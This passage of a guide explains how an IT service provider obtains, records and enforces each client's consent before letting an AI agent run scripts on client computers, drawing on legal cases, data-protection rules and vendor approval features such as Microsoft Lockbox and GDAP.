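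**Shutdown.** Many people can stop the feature but few can restart it, because a mistaken stop delays some tickets, while a mistaken restart can destroy data. The service manager must agree to a restart after a technician stops the feature. If a client stopped it, that client must agree too. Any client can leave without persuading the other 39. Fama and Jensen describe a similar control in mutual funds, where any investor can take assets away from the managers by redeeming a share, without organising the other investors.

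### Clients that hired a provider because they lack the knowledge

A dentist pays an IT provider so that they don't have to think about scripts. Asking the dentist to decide what an AI agent may do could look like handing the work back, and it goes against the advice to leave decisions to the people with the relevant knowledge.

The objection is right about single scripts, which is why the technician decides on those. But decisions about activation and permitted actions also require knowledge that isn't technical. A dentist can't assess a command that edits the Windows registry, but knows which files the practice needs, when patients are in the building and how long it could manage without its records. The dentist can therefore decide whether software may delete files there before a person has checked. The provider can explain the rest in a page of plain language, because explaining one feature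 takes little effort.

The reply is weaker when nobody at the client has time to read the page. Such a client will probably accept whatever the provider recommends, which gives the provider real authority over activation too. The client's formal right still matters because it can refuse or withdraw later. But the provider should recommend cautiously and leave the feature off if the client says it can't judge. Conversely, a client's own IT staff may know its servers better than the provider does, and could reasonably ask to approve individual actions on them.

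### Slower approval without fewer failures

The other objection is supported by data from DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams about how they work. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, was associated with worse delivery performance. It found no evidence that teams with more formal outside review had fewer failed changes. Slow approval can add risk, because teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches. DORA published that research in 2019, but the book *Accelerate* (2018), quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, had already reported much the same from the surveys of 2014 to 2017.

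These are correlations. DORA notes that teams often add approvals after failures, so some of the slow teams may have had problems before they added approvals. The settings also differ, because a software team can usually test a change automatically before release and restore the old version if it fails, but a provider can't restore a client's only copy of a file after a script deletes it.

The finding does not count against approval itself. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change and that the review be recorded as part of the work, which also keeps the author and the approver separate. It leaves boards with the larger decisions that trade business risk against speed. *The New Change Management*, by the consultancy Forrester, similarly reports that sending every change to a board had no correlation with better availability or fewer failures, but that effective change management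 correlated strongly with availability.

The objection therefore applies to having a weekly committee approve single actions and to sending each script to the client. It is weak against letting the client decide on activation, because that decision happens once and delays no later ticket. It also applies to some of the provider's own technicians. DORA says boards miss errors because people far from a change may not understand its implications. A technician who has never dealt with a client may know no more about its folders than a board would, so the invented provider sends each request first to someone who works with that client regularly.

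## Announcing a feature and obtaining consent to it

Suppose a provider emails its 40 clients on a Friday to say that its AI agent will start running clean-up scripts on their computers on Monday. Every client that reads the email knows about the agent, but none has agreed to it.

A notice tells the client about a feature, but the provider needs the client's consent to gain new permissions. After reading an email announcing the feature, a client can ask questions, copy a folder somewhere safe or complain, but the provider has the same permissions as before. If the contract didn't already allow an AI agent to run scripts on the client's machines, the email doesn't allow it either.

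A client that doesn't answer a request for consent has not consented, so the feature stays off. A notice doesn't require an answer, because the client may be well informed without replying.

### What makes a yes count

Lawyers have had to draw the same distinction in their own use of AI. *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025), from Illinois ARDC, the commission that registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, includes a sample policy, a client notice and a consent form. The samples are nonbinding and not intended to set a standard of practice. They cover putting clients' information into generative AI, so they address disclosure of that information more than damage to systems. They are still a good model, because a law firm, like a provider, holds other people's data and usually knows more about the tool than those people do.

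Under the sample policy, a client must receive a clear explanation of the purpose, the type of data, the type of tool, the risks and the safeguards before consenting. Illinois ARDC adds that this explanation must be separate from other materials and that the client must have a chance to ask questions first. A provider therefore has to send the corrected capability sheet on its own, not with the annual renewal. Otherwise, a client could agree to "AI-assisted maintenance" without learning that the agent can delete files permanently.

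The person who agrees must also have the authority to do so. The sample policy lets a client consent for its own personal data, or for data it lawfully controls or processes. A lawyer with reason to doubt that authority must wait for confirmation. In the invented example, the bookkeeper who reported the full disk can't agree on her firm's behalf. Her director may not be free to agree either, if the firm's customers have forbidden it to let AI handle their files. The policy calls such limits "flow-down restrictions" and gives public procurement rules as an example.

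A client needs a real option to refuse. If refusing means losing its IT support at the end of the month, its consent shows only that it had no time to find another provider. Slower service would be an acceptable result of refusing, and a fair charge for the technician's extra time might be too, provided the client knows about it beforehand. The invented provider can switch the feature off for one client at a time, so a client that refuses loses only the agent's speed.

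Consent also requires an affirmative step that the client wouldn't have taken otherwise, such as signing a form or choosing "yes". Paying the monthly invoice doesn't count, because the client would have paid it anyway.

Consent must state what it covers. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how an automated check on the company's coding agent decides whether a user has asked for a risky action. A request to force-push a particular branch authorises the force-push, which can overwrite colleagues' work, but a general request to clean up the repository doesn't. By the same reasoning, a client that asks its provider to keep its computers running hasn't authorised anyone to empty "Export_old".

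Finally, the client must be able to withdraw consent. The Illinois samples allow this at any time and for any reason, and Illinois ARDC makes the withdrawal effective from the day the firm receives it, not retroactively. Similarly, a provider can stop further scripts from running but can't undo deletions already made. Scripts already waiting for an offline machine are harder to handle, because the invented provider doesn't yet know whether switching the feature off cancels them. Until it finds out, someone has to cancel them by hand.

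Under the sample policy, clients have no right to refuse "system-wide" tools, such as email filtering, cybersecurity or automated billing. This exemption is for tools a firm uses in its own operations, which might include an agent that schedules the provider's technicians. It does not cover an agent that runs scripts on clients' laptops, although a provider could be tempted to claim it does because remote management tools are also administrative and security software.

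A provider that runs an untested script is still to blame for doing so, even if the client signed a consent form. Similarly, 2Civility, a website of the Illinois Supreme Court's professionalism commission, describes notice, opt-outs and consent in the guide as extra safeguards that don't shift risk from the lawyer to the client.

### From release note to signed amendment

The table below lists the usual ways companies tell customers about a new feature or ask them to accept it, ordered from the weakest evidence of consent to the strongest.

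| Practice | What the client does | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Release note or revised help page | Nothing, and probably never sees it | Proof that the information was public |
| Message inside the software | Nothing, unless its own staff sign in | Notice to whoever was signed in |
| Email to a named contact, with a start date | Reads it, perhaps | Notice |
| New terms that apply if the client carries on | Carries on | Notice, and an arguable claim to consent |
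| Email with a deadline for objections | Objects or stays silent | A clear refusal from those who object; permission from the others only if they had agreed that silence would count |
| Form with "yes" already selected | Clicks "continue" | Weak evidence of consent |
| Form with nothing selected, sent to someone with authority | Chooses | Consent to whatever the form describes |
| Signed amendment listing the permitted actions | Reads, negotiates, signs | Consent, with the best proof |

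Which form of consent shows more understanding can depend on how the document is written. A signature on a 30-page renewal, with the AI clause on page 26, may show less understanding than a click on a short, plain form.

An opt-out is weaker than consent because a client can refuse only a feature it knows about. *The Importance of Opting In*, a post on the law-firm blog Internet and Technology Law, quotes the privacy activist Thorin Klosowski as saying that companies like opt-outs because they know people won't look for the setting.

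Clients can make an opt-out legitimate by agreeing to it beforehand. For example, a contract might provide that certain kinds of changes take effect 30 days after an email announcing them unless the client objects. The client has then consented to a procedure, and how meaningful that consent is depends on how well the contract describes the changes. A client can form a clear expectation from "new read-only reports" but not from "improvements to the service", which could cover anything.

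### Where the provider's acceptance stops

Vendors usually ask for consent from the provider, which holds the account. When an administrator there clicks "accept", the provider is bound by the vendor's terms. The click gives the provider no new rights over its clients' machines, because those rights come only from the clients.

Suppose one of the invented provider's clients signed a contract in 2022 to have its computers monitored, maintained and supported. This year the vendor adds a ticket agent to the provider's plan and revises its terms. The provider's administrator accepts them, and the agent can now run scripts as System on that client's laptops. The client's contract hasn't changed since 2022, and the provider has neither told the client about the agent nor asked for its consent. Whether "maintained" covers an agent that writes its own scripts depends on how the contract is read,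 and neither side probably had such an agent in mind when they signed it.

Vendors' terms may also give the provider duties it hasn't noticed. The Association of Corporate Counsel, a body for in-house lawyers, reviewed how Microsoft, Google and Adobe had added AI to their office software. All three split their AI terms across multiple documents and left customers with the risk if employees broke the rules. Before accepting the terms, a provider should look in particular for any clause in which it promises that its clients have agreed.

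Internet and Technology Law recommends that vendors offer the opt-in to the customer's highest-level administrator, which works inside a single company. In a provider's console, however, that administrator is usually one of the provider's employees, so a vendor that followed the advice would be asking the provider for consent when it should be asking the client.

News of a change also tends to reach providers but not their clients. When Atera let playbooks run high-risk actions without pausing for the end user, it put the change in its release notes. A provider might read those, but a dentist whose laptops were affected had no reason to.

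### How Anthropic changed a default

Anthropic used several of these methods at once when it rolled out a new default this year for Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most such actions. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews them instead, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The difference matters to a provider whose technicians use Claude Code to write or run scripts for clients.

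Developers initially had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and gave the command to enable it. This was in late March, according to Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had never set a default would get the new mode and see a notice in the product. Those who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch. A default fixed by a Team administrator would not change.

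Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through the API or a cloud platform still had to turn on auto mode themselves. Anthropic said it did this to give administrators time to review the change. It expected to change the default for these customers in the coming month and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It also said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default.

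The Enterprise opt-in for Claude Code has since ended. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan and cloud platform. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code* dates version 2.1.268 to 10 September, so the change came after that. The promise of 22 October covers Claude's apps more widely and may concern a later step. To check whether the warning came in time, an Enterprise administrator can compare the date of any email with the date their developers received version 2.1.283.

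Administrators can still turn auto mode off for everyone or set Manual as the default. Anthropic also made an exception for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health information. Their sessions start in Manual mode unless something else sets the mode.

By the conditions above, the August announcement did well on information. It explained the reasons, gave test results and told users how to switch back, which takes a keystroke. Asking people who had already chosen another default was also better than overriding them. But the change did not meet the condition that everyone else actively agree to it, so software took over approving commands even for users who had never touched the setting and had missed the notice.

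The provider's clients had no part in the announcement or the consent. How much warning they indirectly got depended on the plan their provider had bought. A small provider on a Team plan had seven days' notice, while a large company on an Enterprise plan had more than a month, even though the small provider's technicians might be able to reach many other organisations' machines. The health exception also depends on the provider's account, so a provider doesn't get it merely because one of its clients is a dental practice.

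A provider can set the mode in its managed settings, even when the current default is the one it wants, so that it doesn't depend on the vendor's choice. Defaults can also differ between uses of the same product. From version 2.1.302, unattended Claude Code runs start in Manual mode if no one has set a mode, and the software denies any call that needs approval unless the provider has arranged a way to approve it. Before that version, some of these runs could start in auto mode.

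### A consent switch that starts in the "on" position

*Configuring AI Consent*, a help page from the backup software company Veeam, states that its Data Cloud service requires a customer's "explicit consent" before the customer uses AI features. An administrator sees a request for consent the first time they log in to a new organisation. The same page states that all AI features are enabled by default.

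The two statements may be compatible, since the switches might start on but have no effect until the administrator answers. Veeam doesn't explain what happens if the administrator closes the request without answering, and an administrator who clicks through with every switch already on has done very little to agree. A provider can check this by opening a new organisation and noting the state of each switch before and after answering the request.

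Veeam sensibly has separate switches for generative AI, for other machine learning such as ransomware detection, and for the use of anonymised data to improve its models, so a customer can allow one and refuse another. But the Veeam Intelligence chatbot stays available whatever the customer chooses, so the consent page doesn't control all the AI in the product. Withdrawing consent can take up to 24 hours to take effect across all the services.

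The features on that page mostly summarise, detect and recommend, so a day's delay may do little harm. The delay would matter a good deal for an agent that runs scripts. The invented provider's agent makes 100 changes a day across its clients. If a client withdrew consent at nine in the morning, the agent could make two or three more changes to that client's machines before the next day.

Whoever holds the administrator role can change these settings. If the provider holds it, Veeam will have recorded a consent that the client may not know about.

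### What contract and data protection law require

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. In a managed service, the client is usually the controller and the provider is its processor. The company that runs the AI model is often a further processor. Article 28(2) forbids a processor from engaging another without the controller's prior written authorisation, which can be specific or general.

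With specific authorisation, the client approves each company by name. With general authorisation, it agrees in advance that the provider may add or replace companies, and the provider must announce each intended change so that the client can object. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its guidelines that failing to object in time may count as authorising the change under a general authorisation, but that an unanswered request for specific authorisation counts as refused.

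Article 28(2) covers who handles personal data, so it doesn't determine what an agent may do to a machine. If the vendor gives the agent the power to delete files but uses only companies the client has already authorised, the article requires no new announcement. Article 28(3) offers some protection because it generally limits a processor to the controller's documented instructions, and the GDPR counts erasing personal data as processing. An agent that deleted a client's staff records without such an instruction could therefore put the provider in breach, even if the client had approved every company in the chain.

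The Court of Justice of the EU considered what counts as a positive act in *Planet49* (2019). A company ran an online lottery whose entry form included a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies that tracked the entrant's browsing. The court held that this was not valid consent, because someone who leaves a ticked box alone may not have read the text or even noticed the box. It also held that clicking the button to enter the lottery didn't amount to agreeing to the cookies. A client that buys IT support and finds an AI agent included is in a similar position, but the case concerned individuals' privacy and doesn't govern a contract in which one company lets another manage its computers.

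American courts have dealt with a similar problem when companies change their contracts. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including an arbitration clause, and a customer kept using the service for four years without learning of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the new terms didn't bind him because a customer has no duty to keep checking whether the other side has changed the contract.

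Even clear notice may not be enough to bind customers to a new term. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the bank announced a new arbitration clause in an insert with customers' bills, relying on contracts that allowed it to change the terms. A California appeals court refused to enforce the clause because the power to change terms didn't extend to a kind of term the original contracts had never dealt with. A provider could face the same argument if it used a clause about "updating the services" to introduce an agent that deletes files.

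Both customers were consumers, and the disputes were about arbitration. Other American courts have enforced new terms against customers who had clear notice and kept using the service, and a court may expect more of a business that signed a negotiated contract. A provider with clients in several places can't assume that one form of notice will work for all of them, and getting a signature often costs less than finding out whether notice alone is enough.

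### Authorisation in computer-misuse law

Computer-misuse laws also depend on permission. Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, an act on a computer is unauthorised unless the person who does it, or causes it, is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide on that act, or has consent from someone who is. The bookkeeper's "go ahead" might not count as consent, because the bookkeeper may not be entitled to decide. The offences also require the person to know that the access or act is unauthorised, so a technician who honestly misreads the contract as giving permission does not commit them.

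The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how the Supreme Court narrowed the second part in *Van Buren* (2021). Someone exceeds their access by entering files or folders that are off limits to them. Using permitted access for a bad purpose isn't enough. A provider normally has permission to enter the whole machine, so this part of the statute would probably be little help to a client whose folder disappeared. A separate provision covers intentional damage, which would hardly include an agent's mistake.

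*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission is enough when the platform objects. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and sued in November 2025. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Power Ventures* (2016), in which a site was liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook objected, even though users had let it into their accounts.

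The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold and then, on 4 August, vacated it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's machine to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but the user's own browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. They kept the ruling narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as declining to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a footnote left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

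Amazon asked the full court for a rehearing on 18 August (FindLaw), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

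Perplexity's success should give a provider little reassurance. If an AI agent is only a tool, a court will look for the person or company using it, and on a client's laptop that is likely to be the provider. The technical facts also differ, because a remote management tool sends commands from a server straight to the client's machines. Ropes & Gray warns that a court may judge such direct contact differently.

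The case matters more for cloud services, where the provider may need permission from someone besides the client. A client can let an agent into its own laptops, but if the agent also signs in to the client's online bookkeeping account, the bookkeeping service's terms may forbid it. Breaking such terms can be expensive even when it isn't hacking. Ropes & Gray gives the example of the company hiQ, which won an appeal ruling that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access. The trial court still found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ later accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

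### When notice is enough

Asking for consent takes time, and a safer setting doesn't protect clients while the provider waits for their answers. Suppose the invented provider wants deleted files to go to the recycle bin instead of disappearing at once. It asks its 40 clients, and 16 haven't replied after 20 working days. If the agent proposes one hard-to-undo change per client every two days, it will have proposed about 160 for those 16 clients by then, and any deletions among them will still have been permanent. The provider should make the change and tell everyone.

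Anthropic makes a similar case for its new default. In its own tests, automated review stopped more dangerous commands than people did. Many users had also already switched their checks off. If Anthropic had waited for each of them to opt in, those at most risk would probably have been the last to do so.

That argument is strong unless a change gives the tool more authority, in which case it is much weaker. A provider can check for this by comparing what the tool can do to a particular client's systems before and after the change. The provider needs the client's consent if the tool can now take a new kind of action, reach more machines or data, take instructions from more people, or act where it used to wait for a person. Otherwise, notice is usually enough.

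Whether notice is enough may depend on the client. Auto mode adds a check for a technician who had been running Claude Code with its checks bypassed, but it replaces human review with automated review for one who had been reading and approving every command. A provider that has promised its clients that a technician approves every change can't adopt auto mode for that work on notice alone. Even if automated review is safer on average, that average includes people who approve without reading, and these clients paid for a technician who reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

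The invented provider applied the test to seven changes:

| Change | New authority over the client's systems? | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files go to the recycle bin | No, less than before | Makes the change, then gives notice |
| The vendor repairs a security flaw | No | Installs the repair, then gives notice |
| A newer AI model runs the agent, from the same company | No new permissions, but it may behave differently | Repeats its test on the spare laptop and gives notice beforehand |
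| A different company runs the AI model | Yes, over data: another company receives it | Gets whatever authorisation the contract and Article 28(2) require |
| The agent can restart machines during working hours | Yes | Asks for consent |
| Clean-up scripts no longer wait for a technician | Yes | Asks for consent |
| The agent can manage phones as well as laptops | Yes | Asks for consent |

A new model is the hardest case because its permissions stay the same, but it may use them for riskier actions, such as proposing deletions where the old model only listed files. If tests on the spare laptop show such a difference, the provider should obtain consent for the change.

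Vendors and providers will be inclined to describe any change as a safety improvement, but many changes also let the agent do more. An update might add a check on deletions and also let the agent work overnight. The provider can switch on the check for everyone and enable overnight work for each client only after that client agrees. If the software can't separate the two, the provider has to ask clients to approve the whole update, and they wait a little longer for the check.

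Switching the feature off never needs consent, because it removes the agent's authority. If the provider stops the agent because of a fault in the product, the provider can restart it without new consent for clients that hadn't stopped it themselves, as long as the repaired feature still matches the description they agreed to.

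## Asking each client and applying the answer

The invented provider has a corrected capability sheet and knows which decisions are up to its clients. It now has to ask all 40 clients about the same feature and make one piece of software follow each client's answer.

### The procedure in order

1. Find the person who can bind the client. This is often whoever signed the service contract, and seldom the person who rings about printers. The provider asks the client in writing who decides, and who stands in when that person is away.
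2. Send that person a request they can refuse. It goes out on its own, gives a date for the answer and explains what happens if the client says no or doesn't reply.
3. Answer questions before the client decides. The provider keeps its written answers with the form, because a client that was told "it never touches the server" agreed on that basis.
4. Record the reply, with the date, the person's name and position, any limits in the client's own words, and the version of the capability sheet they saw. Refusals and missing replies go on the same list.
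5. Set the tool to match. One technician changes the settings and another compares them with the reply. The second technician then tries something the client ruled out, on a harmless test file, to see whether the tool refuses.
6. Confirm the setting to the client, even if the client said no. The technician copies the confirmation from the tool's settings, since copying it from the form would hide any mistake made in step 5.

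A provider can easily stop after step 4, because the paperwork then looks complete even though nothing in the software has changed.

### A sample request

The invented provider sent this request to the director of the bookkeeper's firm, which has 60 laptops and two servers.

> We would like to switch on an AI agent that helps our technicians with support tickets. It will stay off unless you say yes.
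>
> **Actions.** The agent can look up a computer, check its free disk space and read the names of folders and files. It can restart a computer, change power settings, install software from our list and move temporary files to the recycle bin. It can also write and run scripts, which can do almost anything on a computer, including permanently deleting files.
>
> **Machines.** The agent will work on your 60 laptops and any you add later, but not on your two servers.
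>
> **Hours.** It makes changes only on weekdays between 8:00 and 18:00.
>
> **Approval.** One of our technicians reads every script and every deletion before it runs. Small changes that we can reverse, such as a power setting, run without approval. The agent can propose a wrong change, and a technician can miss it.
>
> **Data.** File names, script results and screenshots attached to tickets go to the company that runs the AI model, named on the attached sheet.
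>
> **Log.** We record each change, who approved it, when it ran and what it did. You can ask for your log at any time.
>
> **Withdrawing.** You can withdraw by phone or email at any time, without giving a reason. We will switch the agent off and cancel any waiting scripts, but we may not be able to reverse what it has already done. Your agreement ends after one year unless you renew it.
>
> **If you say no.** Our technicians will carry on as they do now, at the same price. Some tickets will take longer.
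>
> Please choose one: ☐ Yes ☐ Yes, with these limits: ______ ☐ No
>
> Name, position and date: ______
>
> If we hear nothing by 15 January 2027, the agent stays off.

To keep the promise about servers, a technician at the provider has to leave the two servers out of this client's new key before switching anything on.

### How Microsoft and Google ask their customers

Large cloud companies have a similar problem when their engineers need to see a customer's data to fix a fault. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval ask the customer for approval each time. Microsoft's granular delegated administrator privileges (GDAP) cover the broader decision of whether a provider may administer a client's Microsoft cloud services at all. Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)* describes this access as time-bound and says customers must grant it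 explicitly.

The table draws mainly on Microsoft's pages about Lockbox for Microsoft 365 and for its Azure cloud, Microsoft's answers to questions about GDAP, and Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*. A tenant is an organisation's own area in Microsoft's cloud, and a Global Administrator controls nearly everything in it.

| | Lockbox, Microsoft 365 | Lockbox, Azure | Access Approval | GDAP |
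|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A Global Administrator or a named approver | An owner or approver of the subscription; for the whole tenant, a Global Administrator | Anyone with the approver role | A Global Administrator, or a narrower role new this year |
| Scope | Content in the service that the request names | Resources in one subscription, or the tenant | A named resource and everything inside it | A set of administrator roles |
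| How long | At most 4 hours | The time stated in the request | Until a date the approver picks, or until the reason ends | At most two years, with six-month extensions possible |
| Silence | No access; the request lapses after 12 hours | No access; it lapses after four days | No access; it lapses after 14 days or at its own end date | No access; it lapses after 90 days |
| Exempt cases | Legal demands | Emergencies, accidental exposure, legal demands | Some outages and legal requests; Google's standard automated systems | Default roles in a tenant the provider creates; access by other routes, such as Azure Lighthouse |

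Requests in every column expire if no one answers them, but the deadlines vary widely. Twelve hours is reasonable when an engineer is waiting to repair a mailbox, while a director deciding whether to allow an AI agent into the company may need several weeks.

Customer Lockbox protects only customers that have turned it on. If it is off, Microsoft's support engineers follow an internal approval process and can open an organisation's content without its approval, according to ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. In the Microsoft 365 version, a Microsoft manager approves each request before the customer sees it. The customer's log then records what the engineer did and when, but identifies the engineer only as "Microsoft Operator".

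Two details of Lockbox are worth copying. The Azure version ignores any approver the customer appoints after Microsoft has started processing a request, which is a good reason to settle who decides before asking. Microsoft also leaves sign-in links out of its Microsoft 365 Lockbox emails. A provider should do the same, because an email asking a director to approve software that can delete files looks a lot like fraud.

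A customer can use Google Cloud's Access Approval without anyone reading the requests, because the customer can give the approver role to a service account, which is an account for software. Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* also lists the status "policy-approved" for requests approved by a rule. Each approval covers any Google employee who matches its conditions, such as the reason and location. The customer can revoke an approval at any time, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*.

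Google marks some urgent access as "auto-approved", so the customer can at least see it afterwards. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, Google also exempts its standard automated systems if the code they run has passed a review by several parties. That is reasonable for fixed code, but a provider that copied the exemption for "automated systems" would also exempt its AI agent, which writes new scripts that nobody has reviewed.

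Approval also slows support down. Google Cloud warns that Access Approval may increase response times dramatically, and that its service commitments don't apply to disruption to the extent that the feature affects it. It advises against using the feature for projects that need rapid support. A provider should tell clients just as plainly about the delays that the clients' limits will cause.

GDAP is the closest match to the invented provider's situation, because a client uses it to give a provider access. The client's administrator opens a link and selects "Approve all", according to Microsoft's *Customer approval of partner GDAP request*, which mentions no way to accept only some of the roles. The provider can later turn on automatic extension, which adds six months each time the end date arrives. According to Microsoft's *Expire granular relationships and extend granular delegated admin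 privileges (GDAP)*, a provider can do this for up to 25 relationships at once, without asking the clients again. Microsoft emails neither side about the change, according to its earlier *GDAP frequently asked questions*.

A client that agreed to one year of access might therefore find that its provider still has access in the third year. Microsoft doesn't allow automatic extension for a relationship that includes the Global Administrator role, although the provider can remove that role and then extend the rest. Rackspace tells its clients in *M365 Granular delegated admin permissions (GDAP) Process* that they will have to approve again once the relationship expires. The invented provider follows the same rule for its AI agent.

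Clients can now assign these decisions more precisely. Asböck's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) describes a role for accepting, reviewing and ending providers' access, without control over the tenant's broader settings. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports a similar role for approving Lockbox requests. Neither role would let a client stop a script on a laptop, because a remote management tool reaches the laptop by a different route.

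### The replies from 40 clients

Suppose 22 of the invented provider's clients accept, 8 accept with limits, 4 refuse and 6 don't answer. The provider counts silence as a refusal, so the feature is active for 30 clients. It would be active for 36 if silence counted as acceptance.

The six clients that didn't answer have about 375 machines between them. At the average rate, the agent would make 15 changes a day on those machines, including three that are hard to undo, for organisations that may never have opened the email. Of the 34 clients that answered, 12 refused or set limits. If the other six did so at the same rate, about two of them would refuse or set limits, and the provider couldn't tell which. The real number could easily be higher or lower, since clients that ignore a request may differ from those that answer it.

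Of the eight clients that set limits, five want no changes during opening hours and two want the agent only to read. The eighth, a dental practice, wants the agent to keep out of its X-ray folder.

The invented software can't apply limits like these to a single client, so the provider builds a filter between the agent and the remote management tool. The filter checks each call against the client's list and the time of day, and blocks any that aren't allowed. It can block "run script" for the dental practice, but it can't reliably determine which folders a script will access. The provider explains this and offers the practice the read-only setting, which the practice accepts.

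| Reply | Clients | Machines (about) | Agent | What it may do | When changes may run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22 | 1,375 | On | Everything in the request | Weekdays, 8:00 to 18:00 |
| Yes, outside opening hours | 5 | 310 | On | Everything in the request | Weekdays, 18:00 to 20:00, with a technician on duty |
| Yes, reading only | 3 | 190 | On | Look up machines, disk space and file names | Never |
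| No | 4 | 250 | Off | Nothing | Never |
| No answer | 6 | 375 | Off | Nothing | Never |

The provider creates no key for the ten clients in the last two rows, so the agent couldn't reach their machines even if someone switched it on by mistake. The provider sends the six clients that didn't reply one reminder and then calls them. It sends no further requests to the four that refused, because a client that has to keep refusing may eventually agree just to stop the emails.

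### When the settings stop matching the answers

An account-wide setting can override an individual client's answer. In *Granular Remote Desktop Settings Per Customer*, Ian Morris describes an accident at a provider that uses Atera. Someone opened a dropdown list on a settings page, assuming it only displayed options, and changed the default remote access tool for thousands of devices. The software began uninstalling the approved tool or queued it for removal. Another tool already on some machines became the active one, and customers asked why this had happened without their consent. Morris asked Atera for a confirmation prompt, clear log entries and a way to restrict who can change the default. This report comes from a single Atera user, but other tools also have account-wide settings. According to Datto, a policy in Datto RMM can apply to one site or to every site in the account.

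A vendor can also change a default while a client does nothing. On 9 July, Microsoft (2026) introduced a setting that lets its Copilot assistant use AI models on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The setting was initially off, but Microsoft said it would turn the setting on for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator had selected "No users". Berry (2026) reports that it did so.

Leaving one setting off may not keep a similar setting off when it is added later. Microsoft kept its general setting for Anthropic's models off by default in the EU and the UK. It then announced a second setting for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint that, capacity permitting, would be on by default from 4 May even where the first was off. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces the notice. Microsoft encourages all administrators to check which setting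 they have.

The invented provider checks for such changes with a second test client whose recorded answer is "no". If the agent becomes active there, a default has probably overridden the real refusals too. A logged action for any client that refused also suggests this. The provider restores the right setting and tells the affected clients. It sends a new approval request only if it wants to keep the new behaviour.

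When a provider turns Atera's Robin off for a client and later turns it back on, Atera restores the last saved settings. If a client withdraws its approval and later changes its mind, the provider should therefore ask for approval again, and a technician should compare the restored settings with the new answer.

New machines may join a group without anyone deciding to add them. Atera's *Release Notes 2026* (2026) describes dynamic groups, which a provider defines by properties such as the operating system version. Atera updates the membership and applies the group's automation profiles to its devices. This is convenient for a replacement laptop but risky for a new server. The provider can spot the problem by comparing the number of machines the agent can reach with the number in the client's confirmation. The sample request covers new laptops in advance, so the provider needs a new request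 only for other kinds of machine and for machines that arrive because the client has bought another company, since that company's files may be subject to different promises.

A feature may gain abilities after a client has agreed to it. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, handles this well for connected apps. When a developer adds permissions to an app, GitHub asks the owner of each account that installed it, and the app keeps its old permissions until that owner approves. The invented provider's filter has much the same effect, because it blocks any kind of call that isn't on the client's list. The filter can't detect when an existing action starts doing more, such as an installer that begins accepting software from outside the provider's list. The quarterly test on the spare laptop should reveal that. If the test shows new authority over the client's systems, the provider blocks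 the action and asks the client again.

A signature from someone without authority is harder to notice. It may come to light because the position on the form doesn't match the contract, or because another director objects when the confirmation arrives. Sometimes the account that gave consent belongs to the provider. Microsoft explains that, in its cloud, a provider with certain administrator roles can record a client's consent to the provider's own app and later replace it with consent to wider permissions.

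The software can also give people authority that their employer never considered. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* advises customers to remove the AI Administrator role from anyone who shouldn't be able to consent for the whole tenant. A client that gave an employee this role just to look after Copilot may not realise that the employee can now give that consent.

If the provider doubts that a signatory had authority, it switches the agent off for that client and asks someone who has it. Consent from an authorised director remains valid after the director leaves, because the director gave it on the company's behalf. The provider should still send the successor a copy of the confirmation and a reminder that the client can withdraw consent. If the client's ownership changes, the provider should ask again.

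### Forty configurations or a few packages

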